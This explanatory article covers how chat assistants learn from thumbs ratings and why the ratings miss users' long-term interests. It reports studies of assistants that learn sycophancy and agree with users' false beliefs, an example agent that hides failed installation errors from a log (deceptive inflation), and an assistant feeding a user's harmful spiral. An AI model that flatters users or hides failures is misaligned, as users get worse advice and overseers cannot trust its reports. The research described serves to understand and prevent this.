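# What Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Ratings Miss About Users' Interests

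## How a click on a chatbot's reply becomes training data

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. These products show two small buttons next to a reply, usually a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. In Gemini the buttons read "Good response" and "Bad response", and a user who clicks one may also pick a reason or write a comment, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. In Meta's assistant, a user can press and hold a reply to put a heart on it. A click of this kind is a rating, which expresses the user's approval or disapproval of one reply.

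Developers have good reasons to want ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that ratings cost the company nothing and keep arriving for as long as people use the product, and that satisfied users are good for business. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta add that paid annotators, the usual alternative, follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their judgements may not match what everyday users care about.

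### Training by reward

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only this first training is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then executive orders, internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

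That further training begins with example replies for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning follows, and it can use ratings. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes replies, and each reply receives reward signals, which are numerical scores for how good it was. The training process then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes the same procedure and says it wants the scores to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them.

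The cycle repeats thousands of times, too often for people to score every reply, so a second model, called a reward model, does most of the scoring. It predicts how people would judge each reply, and its predictions serve as the reward signal. Because these predictions are only estimates, training an assistant solely to maximize them can make it write ungrammatical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant moves further from its starting point, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO* when summarizing the standard method.

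### Pairs from annotators, single labels from users

In that standard method the judgements come from paid annotators. An annotator reads a prompt with two replies, A and B, and chooses the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r(A) and r(B), and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

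Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen reply preferred) over all the pairs. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing. The labels are also relative, since Lambert notes that the chosen reply need only be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

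A chatbot user normally sees only one reply and, in the great majority of cases, doesn't rate it. Williams and colleagues observe that the method for pairs does not directly apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because there is no second reply to compare. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether another answer would have served the user better.

A thumbs rating always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert is not sure that this makes it better than an annotator's choice. He mentions an open question, going back to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. An annotator who judges replies to a stranger's prompt has less reason to enjoy the flattery.

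Developers can use single labels in two ways. One is to fit a classifier for P(thumbs-up | conversation, reply), the probability that a user who has had this conversation gives this reply a thumbs-up. Each stored reply carries a label y, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The classifier answers with a probability p, and the cross-entropy loss measures how far off it was:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

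If the classifier predicted an 80% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.22 when the user clicked it and 1.61 when the user did not. Training lowers the average loss over all the records. The finished classifier then serves as a reward model, giving higher rewards to replies with a higher predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

Han and colleagues built such a classifier for hearts. Each of their records holds up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a 1 or a 0. A 0 means only that the user didn't give a heart, so a reply that annoyed the user gets the same label as one that the user read with satisfaction and left alone. Lambert describes the same loss function in reward models for mathematics, where a 1 stands for a correct answer. Because the formula is the same in both cases, the meaning of the model's score depends on what the label recorded.

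The other way does without a reward model. KTO, the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, takes its full name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It adjusts the assistant directly on the labelled replies. For each reply it compares the probability that the assistant now gives to that text with the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it:

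r = log(probability now / probability before)

Training pushes r above a reference point for a reply with a good label and below it for a reply with a bad label. The reference point is an estimate of how far the assistant has drifted in general. An S-shaped curve flattens the effect at both ends, so a reply whose r is already extreme hardly changes the assistant any further. This gives some protection against wrong labels, but it risks ignoring correctly labeled replies that are hard to learn from.

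Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with a leading method that trains on pairs of replies, using models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). KTO did as well or better. In one test it kept its lead even when they used only one reply per prompt, so that no pairs remained. However, they made their labels by splitting existing comparisons into good and bad replies. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a training method can work with one yes or no per reply, but it provides no evidence that ordinary users' ratings are sound.

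The method is also suited to repetition. Williams and colleagues ran it in a loop with simulated users, who talked to the latest version of the chatbot and rated it. The researchers then used KTO to train a new version on those ratings, and the cycle began again with that version.

### Adding rewards together

Developers seldom rely on one reward. The simplest way to combine several is a weighted sum:

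R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + w3 r3 + ...

Each r is the score from one reward signal, and each w is its weight. Suppose r1 measures helpfulness as annotators see it, r2 measures safety, and r3 is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The assistant has written two replies to someone's business plan, one frank and one flattering. The first two weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 while the third rises.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Predicted thumbs-up | R when w3 = 0.1 | R when w3 = 0.3 |
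|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The scores in this example are invented, but the weights come from Han and colleagues, who tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, however. In the example, the replies and their scores stay the same, but training starts to favour flattery once the weight on hearts rises above 0.28.

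Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which reply scores highest, so raising one weight has the same effect as lowering all the others. Adding a new reward can dilute the existing ones in the same way. OpenAI came to believe that the changes in its April 2025 update, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened its main reward signal.

### Training, choosing a version, monitoring

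Besides training on ratings, companies use them to help decide which version of an assistant to release, and to watch for signs of trouble after release. Lambert notes that whether the data is used for training or only to compare models varies by application.

Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it randomly gives users different versions of the product and compares their behaviour. It looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. A reward model can do some of this testing before any user sees the new version. Han and colleagues calculate each new version's average predicted score on a fixed set of prompts and propose holding back any version whose score falls. After a release, OpenAI monitors ratings and other early signals, and it can withdraw the version if they look bad.

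Ratings may therefore shape an assistant even if the company never trains on them. If the company releases the best-rated of several candidate versions each time, traits that earn a thumbs-up can build up from version to version. This should happen more slowly than in training, because the company chooses among only a handful of candidates, while a training run uses many thousands of replies.

### From a sore knee to a stored record

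In an invented six-turn conversation, a runner tells an assistant that she has a sore knee three weeks before a half-marathon and asks what to do. The assistant advises her to stop running for ten days and see a physiotherapist. She replies, with some irritation, that she has paid the entry fee and feels fit. The assistant gives way, says that many people train through mild soreness, and offers to draw up a plan. She asks for the plan as a table. In the sixth turn, the assistant gives her a neat table with an encouraging line at the end, and she clicks the thumbs-up.

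She expressed momentary approval of getting the table she had asked for. Her considered preference is what she would choose if she had time to think and could see the alternatives. If she compared this plan the next morning with one that included a week of rest, she might well choose the one with rest. Her long-term interests are what makes her life go better over time by her own considered values, whether or not she notices it when she rates the reply. She wants to be running in ten years, and she needs a healthy knee to do that.

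A user's approval, preference and interest often agree, as when someone asks how many grams of flour make a cup and gets the right number. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down looks the same whether or not they agree. Lambert points to a related distinction in development economics, between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"), and adds that people's preferences keep changing with experience.

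According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, the company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, without the user's identity or raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on the entire conversation after a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. *ChatGPT Export Format* shows that in the data a ChatGPT user can export, the rating itself consists only of an identifier, the conversation's identifier, the word "thumbs_up" or "thumbs_down", and a time. OpenAI's internal copy may hold more.

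For the runner, the steps could look like this if the developer fits a classifier and adds its score to other rewards:

| Step | What passes on | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| From her situation to the conversation | Six messages | Her limp on the stairs, an old injury she did not mention, how much running matters to her |
| From the conversation to the click | One thumbs-up, on the sixth turn | Her opinion of the advice to rest, the strength of her approval, and her reasons, since she wrote no comment |
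| From the click to the stored record | The conversation, the rating and a time | Her identity and her other conversations |
| From the record to a training example | Five turns of context, the plan as the reply, and the label 1 | The time of the click, and any sign that she had been irritated into a decision, except what her wording betrays |
| From the example to the reward model | A predicted chance of a thumbs-up for any reply | Whether the table, the encouragement or the permission to run earned the click |
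| From the reward model to the total reward | One number, R | How much of that number came from predicted approval |

The advice to rest is arguably the best of the three replies, but it fares worst because it has no rating. If the developer keeps only rated replies as examples, the advice stays in the training data only as context for the plan. If the developer counts a missing rating as 0, as Han and colleagues did with missing hearts, the advice becomes an example of a reply that deserves a low score.

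Suppose that the runner's knee swells, she misses the race, and three weeks after her click she asks the assistant about rehabilitation. This second conversation contains evidence about the training plan that the first one lacked. Anthropic does not combine a user's feedback with her other conversations, which protects her privacy but also prevents the injury from being linked to the thumbs-up. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when users have turned off the setting that saves their activity, a rating includes the last 24 hours of their chats. Those chats came before the click and the injury came after it, so the label on the training plan stays at 1 under either policy.

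## What an immediate rating cannot express, in theory

The runner was injured after her click, which is one example of a general limit. A rating depends on what the user has perceived about one reply by the time they click, and on the standards they apply then. If two replies look the same to a user until the click, they are equally likely to get a thumbs-up, however differently they turn out. This would be true even if every user rated every reply carefully. In practice, only some users rate replies, which adds selection bias.

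### What a click leaves out

Users cannot see some of the facts that bear on an answer's quality. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five reports on the web, and the assistant opens two of them and invents the rest. The invented parts may read as well as the others, and a user with time to check them would probably not have needed the summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT's web browsing, where users can rate an answer without seeing the pages the assistant has read.

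Other effects of a reply appear only after the user has rated it. A script for sending invoices may work on the day a user tests it and fail at the end of the month. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a trial in which people rated replies at once and revisited those ratings after acting on the advice. They often changed their minds, especially about accuracy and relevance. The study suggests that early ratings may make an assistant look better than it is because they reward fluency and coherence, which a reader notices immediately.

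Harm can also build up over many conversations without any single reply being at fault. A junior programmer might ask an assistant to fix every bug and give each correct fix a thumbs-up. If each fix reduced her remaining skill at finding bugs by a thousandth, she would never notice a loss, but after a thousand fixes she would have about 37% of her original skill left. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of this kind, a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. It also reviews evidence that people can become emotionally dependent on an assistant that always affirms them, and less tolerant of friction with other people.

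Some of the long-term effects are good. Denton and colleagues report that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have moderate social networks, and that rehearsing a difficult conversation can give a user confidence for the real one. They also say that training on short-term approval is only one of several causes of the harms. But a rating of one reply cannot capture benefits or harms that develop slowly.

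A conversation may change the user's beliefs or values before the user rates it. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) retells a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story. Over several days, the assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. Someone in that state may well approve of the next encouraging reply because of the harm the earlier ones did. More generally, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction. An assistant can therefore satisfy users either by respecting what they want or by shaping it, and their satisfaction does not show which it did. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test whether training can teach an assistant to exploit this.

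People outside the conversation can't rate a reply, even if it affects them. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister, the assistant tells him he was right, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. His sister may be worse off. Denton and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic replies made users less inclined to see their own part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

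A click also cannot reflect better replies the user never saw, such as a plan with a week of rest in the runner's case. This gap also limits research on ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, notes that it has no data on how users would have rated alternative replies.

Finally, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record why someone liked or disliked a reply, or how strongly. If one student likes comments on an essay because they exposed a flaw in the argument, and another likes them because they were kind, both clicks produce the same label. A thumbs-up also counts the same whether the reply rescued someone's business or saved them a minute. Collecting many ratings helps a little, because a reply that 90% of raters like will get a higher predicted score than one that 60% like. But this measures how many people were pleased enough to click, so a reply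 that mildly pleases many people can outscore one that greatly helps a few.

### Judging an assistant by its log

Of these gaps, the one between what happened and what the user saw has the most developed theory. Earlier mathematical work on reinforcement learning from human feedback assumed that the person judging an assistant sees everything that happens. Lang and colleagues instead studied partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what the assistant did or caused.

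Let s be the full course of events, O(s) what the evaluator sees of it, and G(s) its true value by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator does not know s, and so considers every course of events s′ that might lie behind the observation. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the evaluator gives to each. The apparent value of what happened is then the average

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

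The evaluator compares two observations and tends to choose the one with the higher apparent value, following the same formula that reward models use for pairs. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model recovers G_obs, up to a constant that makes no difference, so training maximises apparent value. The evaluator's values are sound in this model, and the problem comes only from the evaluator's limited view.

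In the main example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads a log of the session. The assistant can add a short instruction to the command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and getting CUDA to work earns another 10. A failure loses 5 points if the log shows it and 5 + r if the assistant hides it, where r measures how much the evaluator minds the hiding and is set to 1 here.

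If the log shows the drivers and nothing after them, the assistant either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of 1 − 6 = −5. An evaluator who assigns probability h to a hidden failure will value this log at 1 − 6h. A successful installation always appears in the log and brings the total to 11.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 0.5, so the evaluator values a silent log at −2. If the assistant installs CUDA with errors showing, the average value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, which the evaluator judges correctly. If the assistant hides errors, the true average falls to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but the apparent average rises to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Because 4.5 is higher than 3.5, training will lead the assistant to hide errors. The table adds a case in which CUDA rarely installs and the evaluator is very suspicious.

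| After installing the drivers, the assistant ... | True value (success 50%, h = 0.5) | Apparent value | True value (success 10%, h = 0.9) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA, errors showing | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues call hiding the errors deceptive inflation. They define the evaluator's overestimation of a course of events as max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimation as max(0, G − G_obs). An assistant shows deceptive inflation if, compared with some reference behaviour, it causes more overestimation on average and thereby looks better to the evaluator. Here the average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5 points.

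Suspicion can remove the incentive to hide errors. With these values, showing them looks better once h exceeds 5/6. But a suspicious evaluator also misjudges honest silence. In the right half of the table, CUDA is so unlikely to install that the assistant should stop after the drivers. Because stopping looks like a cover-up, training instead favours attempting the installation with errors visible, which fails nine times out of ten and is actually 3.5 points worse than stopping.

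This is overjustification, in which the assistant reduces the evaluator's underestimation but serves the evaluator's true values less well. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked that week, leaving no time to plan the next week. A chat assistant might do the same by burying a short answer under evidence of effort.

Their central theorem says that these two faults cover every case of a certain kind. If training on apparent value selects a behaviour that is not truly the best, while the truly best behaviour does not look best, then the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short. For any behaviour, on average,

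apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The selected behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that the evaluator weighs every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues call such an evaluator unrealistic but expect real people to cause problems at least as bad. The evaluator also does not know how the assistant behaves in general. An ideal reasoner who knew this exactly would value each behaviour correctly on average, and the problem would disappear.

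The theorem does not show how often real assistants hide failures, or that an evaluator's partial view always causes harm, since the best behaviour may also look best. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs and implies nothing about the assistant's intentions. The proof concerns comparisons, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply. But its key step still applies, because a label that depends only on the log cannot distinguish a hidden failure from an honest stop that leaves the same log.

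Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could correct for the evaluator's limited view, using four versions of their examples and a computed evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three versions, though they attribute one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so a developer cannot learn separate values for the two cases from any number of comparisons. The correction would be even harder for a public chatbot, because the developer would have to know what each user believes about the work behind a reply.

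### When people use more and benefit less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of online media in which people have inconsistent preferences. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A considerate host sees the empty bowl and refills it, although the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. The company in the model likewise wants to benefit its users, but it sees only how long they stay.

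Each user consists of an impulsive self and a considered self, and the model takes the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. Items such as posts or videos arrive one after another. An item is worth v on average to the considered self for as long as that self wants to continue, and spending the same time elsewhere is worth W. After each item the considered self wants more with probability q. But with probability p the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. The expected session length T and the expected benefit S are

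T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the term with q describes the part of the session that the user wanted. The term with p describes the overrun, which lengthens the session while the considered self gains nothing and loses W per item. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Session length T | Benefit S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
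| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Of more lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these users stay for ten items, but one gains ten points from the visit and the other gains nothing. As the company makes its content more moreish, it sees its figures climb steadily until moreishness passes 5/6. The considered self then expects a loss, and the user suddenly stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with exactly zero benefit.

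They do not conclude that companies should avoid everything moreish. Often the same change makes content both more moreish and more valuable, and then session length and benefit can rise together before they diverge. A company has to find out which kind of change it is making, and it cannot do so from session length alone.

The model describes media feeds and applies less directly to ratings. Giving a thumbs-down takes a small act of judgement, so a user who has wasted an hour could use it to report this, which the length of the session doesn't show. In that respect explicit feedback should be better than measures of use. The worry remains for ratings given on impulse, for instance straight after a compliment. The zero-benefit result also assumes that users can estimate their own benefit correctly. People who overestimate it may keep returning even though it leaves them worse off.

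### Advice about an official letter

An invented example illustrates the gap between a user's approval of a reply and its outcome. A self-employed carpenter receives a letter from the tax office asking for copies of three invoices within thirty days. He shows it to an assistant and asks if he needs to worry. The assistant could reassure him that such letters are routine and that the office will write again if the matter is important, or it could take a more cautious view and advise him to send the copies this week and keep proof of posting.

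Suppose the user follows whichever advice he gets, whether to ignore the letter or to send the copies. Sending the copies takes time worth €30. If he ignores the letter, he has a 20% chance of a €600 fine three months later. Of the users who rate, 90% approve of reassurance and 60% approve of being told to do paperwork.

| Reply | Expected thumbs-up rate | Chance of a fine | Expected cost after three months |
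|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 0.9 | 20% | €120 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0% | €30 |

A reward model fitted to these clicks would score the reassuring reply at 0.9 and the cautious one at 0.6. Training then raises the odds of the higher-scoring reply. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this standard formula to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If λ is 0.1, the odds of reassurance over caution grow by a factor of exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. An assistant that began by giving the two replies equally often would end up reassuring 95% of its users, and their average cost would rise from €75 to about €116.

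Waiting for the outcome would only partly correct the ratings. Suppose the carpenters rate the advice again after three months, everyone who was fined gives a thumbs-down, and nobody else changes their mind. The thumbs-up rate for reassurance would fall to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, still above the 0.6 for caution. Most of the reassured carpenters were never fined, and the cautious ones remember the paperwork but don't know whether it spared them a fine.

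A thumbs-down after a €600 loss also counts no more than one after an irritating afternoon. Caution costs €30, so reassurance is the more expensive advice on average once the chance of a €600 fine exceeds 5%. Yet even delayed ratings, from people who know how things turned out, would favour caution only if that chance exceeded one third. Between 5% and one third, they would train the assistant to give the more expensive advice.

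### Whether errors average out over millions of ratings

Collecting millions of ratings reduces the effect of independent errors, such as those from users who press the wrong button or are in a bad mood. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. If 60% of users approve of a reply, a sample of 100 ratings will typically miss that figure by about 5 percentage points, while a sample of a million will miss it by about 0.05 points.

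Even independent noise can do harm when the data for each kind of reply is limited. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested this by randomly flipping some of the labels from simulated annotators and training reward models on them. An assistant then picked the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates. The quality of its choices eventually stopped improving when the reward model was trained on noisy labels, but kept rising when the labels were clean. Picking the highest score favours replies that the reward model has overrated by accident.

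More data, however, does not correct an error that all the raters share, but only measures it more precisely. None of the carpenters knows when they click whether a fine will follow. A million clicks would establish that 90% of them like reassurance, but not whether they will be fined.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that stressful conditions may shift paid annotators' judgement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they calculate how much this would change the average. If a fraction f of the judgements shifts by an amount δ in the same direction, the average shifts by f × δ. For example, if 20% of judgements shift by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points, regardless of how many judgements there are.

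Annotators who work under the same conditions may also make correlated errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the shift harder to estimate but does not change its size. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the effect that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose.

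Training can amplify a small shift in preference. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% widens the gap between two reward scores by about 0.12. With λ at 0.1, as in the carpenter's case, that would make the odds of the favoured reply 3.3 times as high.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for sycophancy, assuming unlimited data. Gentle optimisation makes an assistant agree more with users' false beliefs if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. To find out how common this is, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring reply from more candidates produced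 more agreement on those prompts and more correction on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward already favours.

Those reward models learned from comparisons, and the bias may be worse with thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as with thumbs, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief the prompt expresses. This conjecture is untested. Observations from a live product suggest that users share other rating errors too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often leave clarifying questions unrated and tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common.

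A developer who knows the direction of a shared error can correct for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Applying this penalty requires a reliable way to detect when a reply endorses a false belief. Such a detector would not suffice for the carpenter's letter, because no one can tell from the text of the conversation whether the tax office will impose a fine.

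### Whether perfect preference data would be enough

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that users' preferences would be the wrong thing to aim at even if users saw everything the assistant did, compared all the possible replies and knew how each would turn out. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. People construct such orderings from reasons and from values such as health, honesty or beauty, but the ordering does not include those reasons or values.

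The missing reason for a preference matters when circumstances change. One carpenter prefers the cautious advice because he fears a fine, and another because he thinks a citizen should answer official letters. If the government abolished the fine, only the first would want different advice, even though both had made the same choices before.

Some values also cannot be measured on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two options, yet not consider them equally good. A single reward score cannot represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

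*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether driven by ambition or by pressure from others. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods also treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

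The usual answer is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had time to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, which works when preferences change because someone has learned something but fails when the values themselves change. If a person's desires have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, the later desires are not simply better informed than the earlier ones, and neither set is obviously the real one.

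Edelman and colleagues also point out that somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice, and that preferences alone cannot settle this. The problem is more serious in some cases than in others. Everyone would agree that the carpenter ought to know about the fine, but it is much less clear what a lonely person ought to know before choosing to spend every evening with an AI companion.

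*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that assistants should at minimum be accurate rather than flattering and honest rather than validating. But it justifies that standard by what people want when they reflect on the kind of AI they would like to meet, so its position is closer to informed preferences than its title suggests.

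Preferences can also be good enough for a limited task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the examples of buying groceries, planning a trip and solving mathematics homework, where people readily trade one value against another, such as cost against quality. A score learned from people's choices can be a reasonable guide for such tasks, but it becomes unreliable when a developer uses it for a general assistant that helps someone with many parts of life.

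Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also defend much of current practice by reinterpreting it. In their view, when paid annotators judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, their answers are evidence about a standard for how a good assistant would behave, rather than reports of what they personally want. Such a standard can include respect for the user's long-term values and for other people, so the sister's interests would count as well as those of the man who quarrelled with her.

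This defence fits annotators better than it fits users' clicks. Annotators answer a stated question and follow guidelines, whereas users clicking a thumb are given no specific question. Gemini's "Good response" label comes closer to a question about quality, but users still have to decide what the reply should be good for.

As an alternative, these critics, Edelman and colleagues, want systems to represent values together with their reasons and social meaning. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People describe what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Their answers bring out considerations that a ranking of "keep the baby" against "have an abortion" would hide. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge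 that the approach as a whole remains mostly theoretical, with few working implementations.

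## Who rates, and how the feedback interface shapes the data

Most users rarely click the rating buttons, and those who do can use only the controls the developer provides. Both facts affect what a model learns.

### How many users rate, and which ones

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of its users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down in the first fifteen weeks. About 19% of conversations contained a rating, but users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down were about equally common. People may rate less often at work. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found ratings on 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant at Google. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction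 Ratings* (2018) reports that 16.2% of customers at one chat service left a rating, and 68.1% of those ratings were four or five stars.

Users who rate responses seem to be more enthusiastic and more technical than other users, though the evidence is limited. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through technical forums, social media and a paid survey site, and they sought people who had already given feedback, so the survey cannot show what share of all users rate responses. Respondents who used ChatGPT daily were somewhat more likely than the others to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Among the few who had never used ChatGPT's feedback controls, the most common reason was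 that they did not know about them.

Researchers know less about which tasks and moods lead people to rate. In customer reviews, very satisfied and very dissatisfied people are more likely to rate than those in between. BlenderBot users who sent offensive or provocative messages rated less often than others. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in interviews that people often respond to a bad answer by repeating the request, starting a new chat or doing the work themselves. If they do so without clicking, some of the worst conversations produce no ratings.

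The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that as assistants improve, users may have fewer plain failures to report, which would leave other kinds of conversation over-represented in the ratings.

### How willingness to click distorts the score

Selection bias is distortion that arises because the users who rate, and the moments they rate, differ from other users and moments. It can mislead a developer even if users always rate honestly.

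Suppose a developer tests two versions of an assistant on 100,000 replies each, and both satisfy the user 70% of the time. The plain version stops once it has answered. The cheerful version adds a line wishing the user luck, which makes nobody more satisfied but prompts more of the pleased users to click. Let s be the share of replies that satisfy the user, u the chance that a pleased user clicks the thumbs-up, and d the chance that a displeased user clicks the thumbs-down. The positivity rate, meaning the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, is then

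positivity rate = s × u / (s × u + (1 − s) × d)

The table adds a third version, which is cheerful but less useful.

| Version | s | u | d | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 2% | 4% | 1,400 | 1,200 | 54% |
| Cheerful | 70% | 4% | 4% | 2,800 | 1,200 | 70% |
| Cheerful, less useful | 60% | 4% | 4% | 2,400 | 1,600 | 60% |

The cheerful version gains 16 percentage points without satisfying one more user. The less useful version fails 10,000 more users than the plain one and still gets a better score. Dividing the thumbs-up by the thumbs-down shows where the error comes from:

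thumbs-up / thumbs-down = s / (1 − s) × u / d

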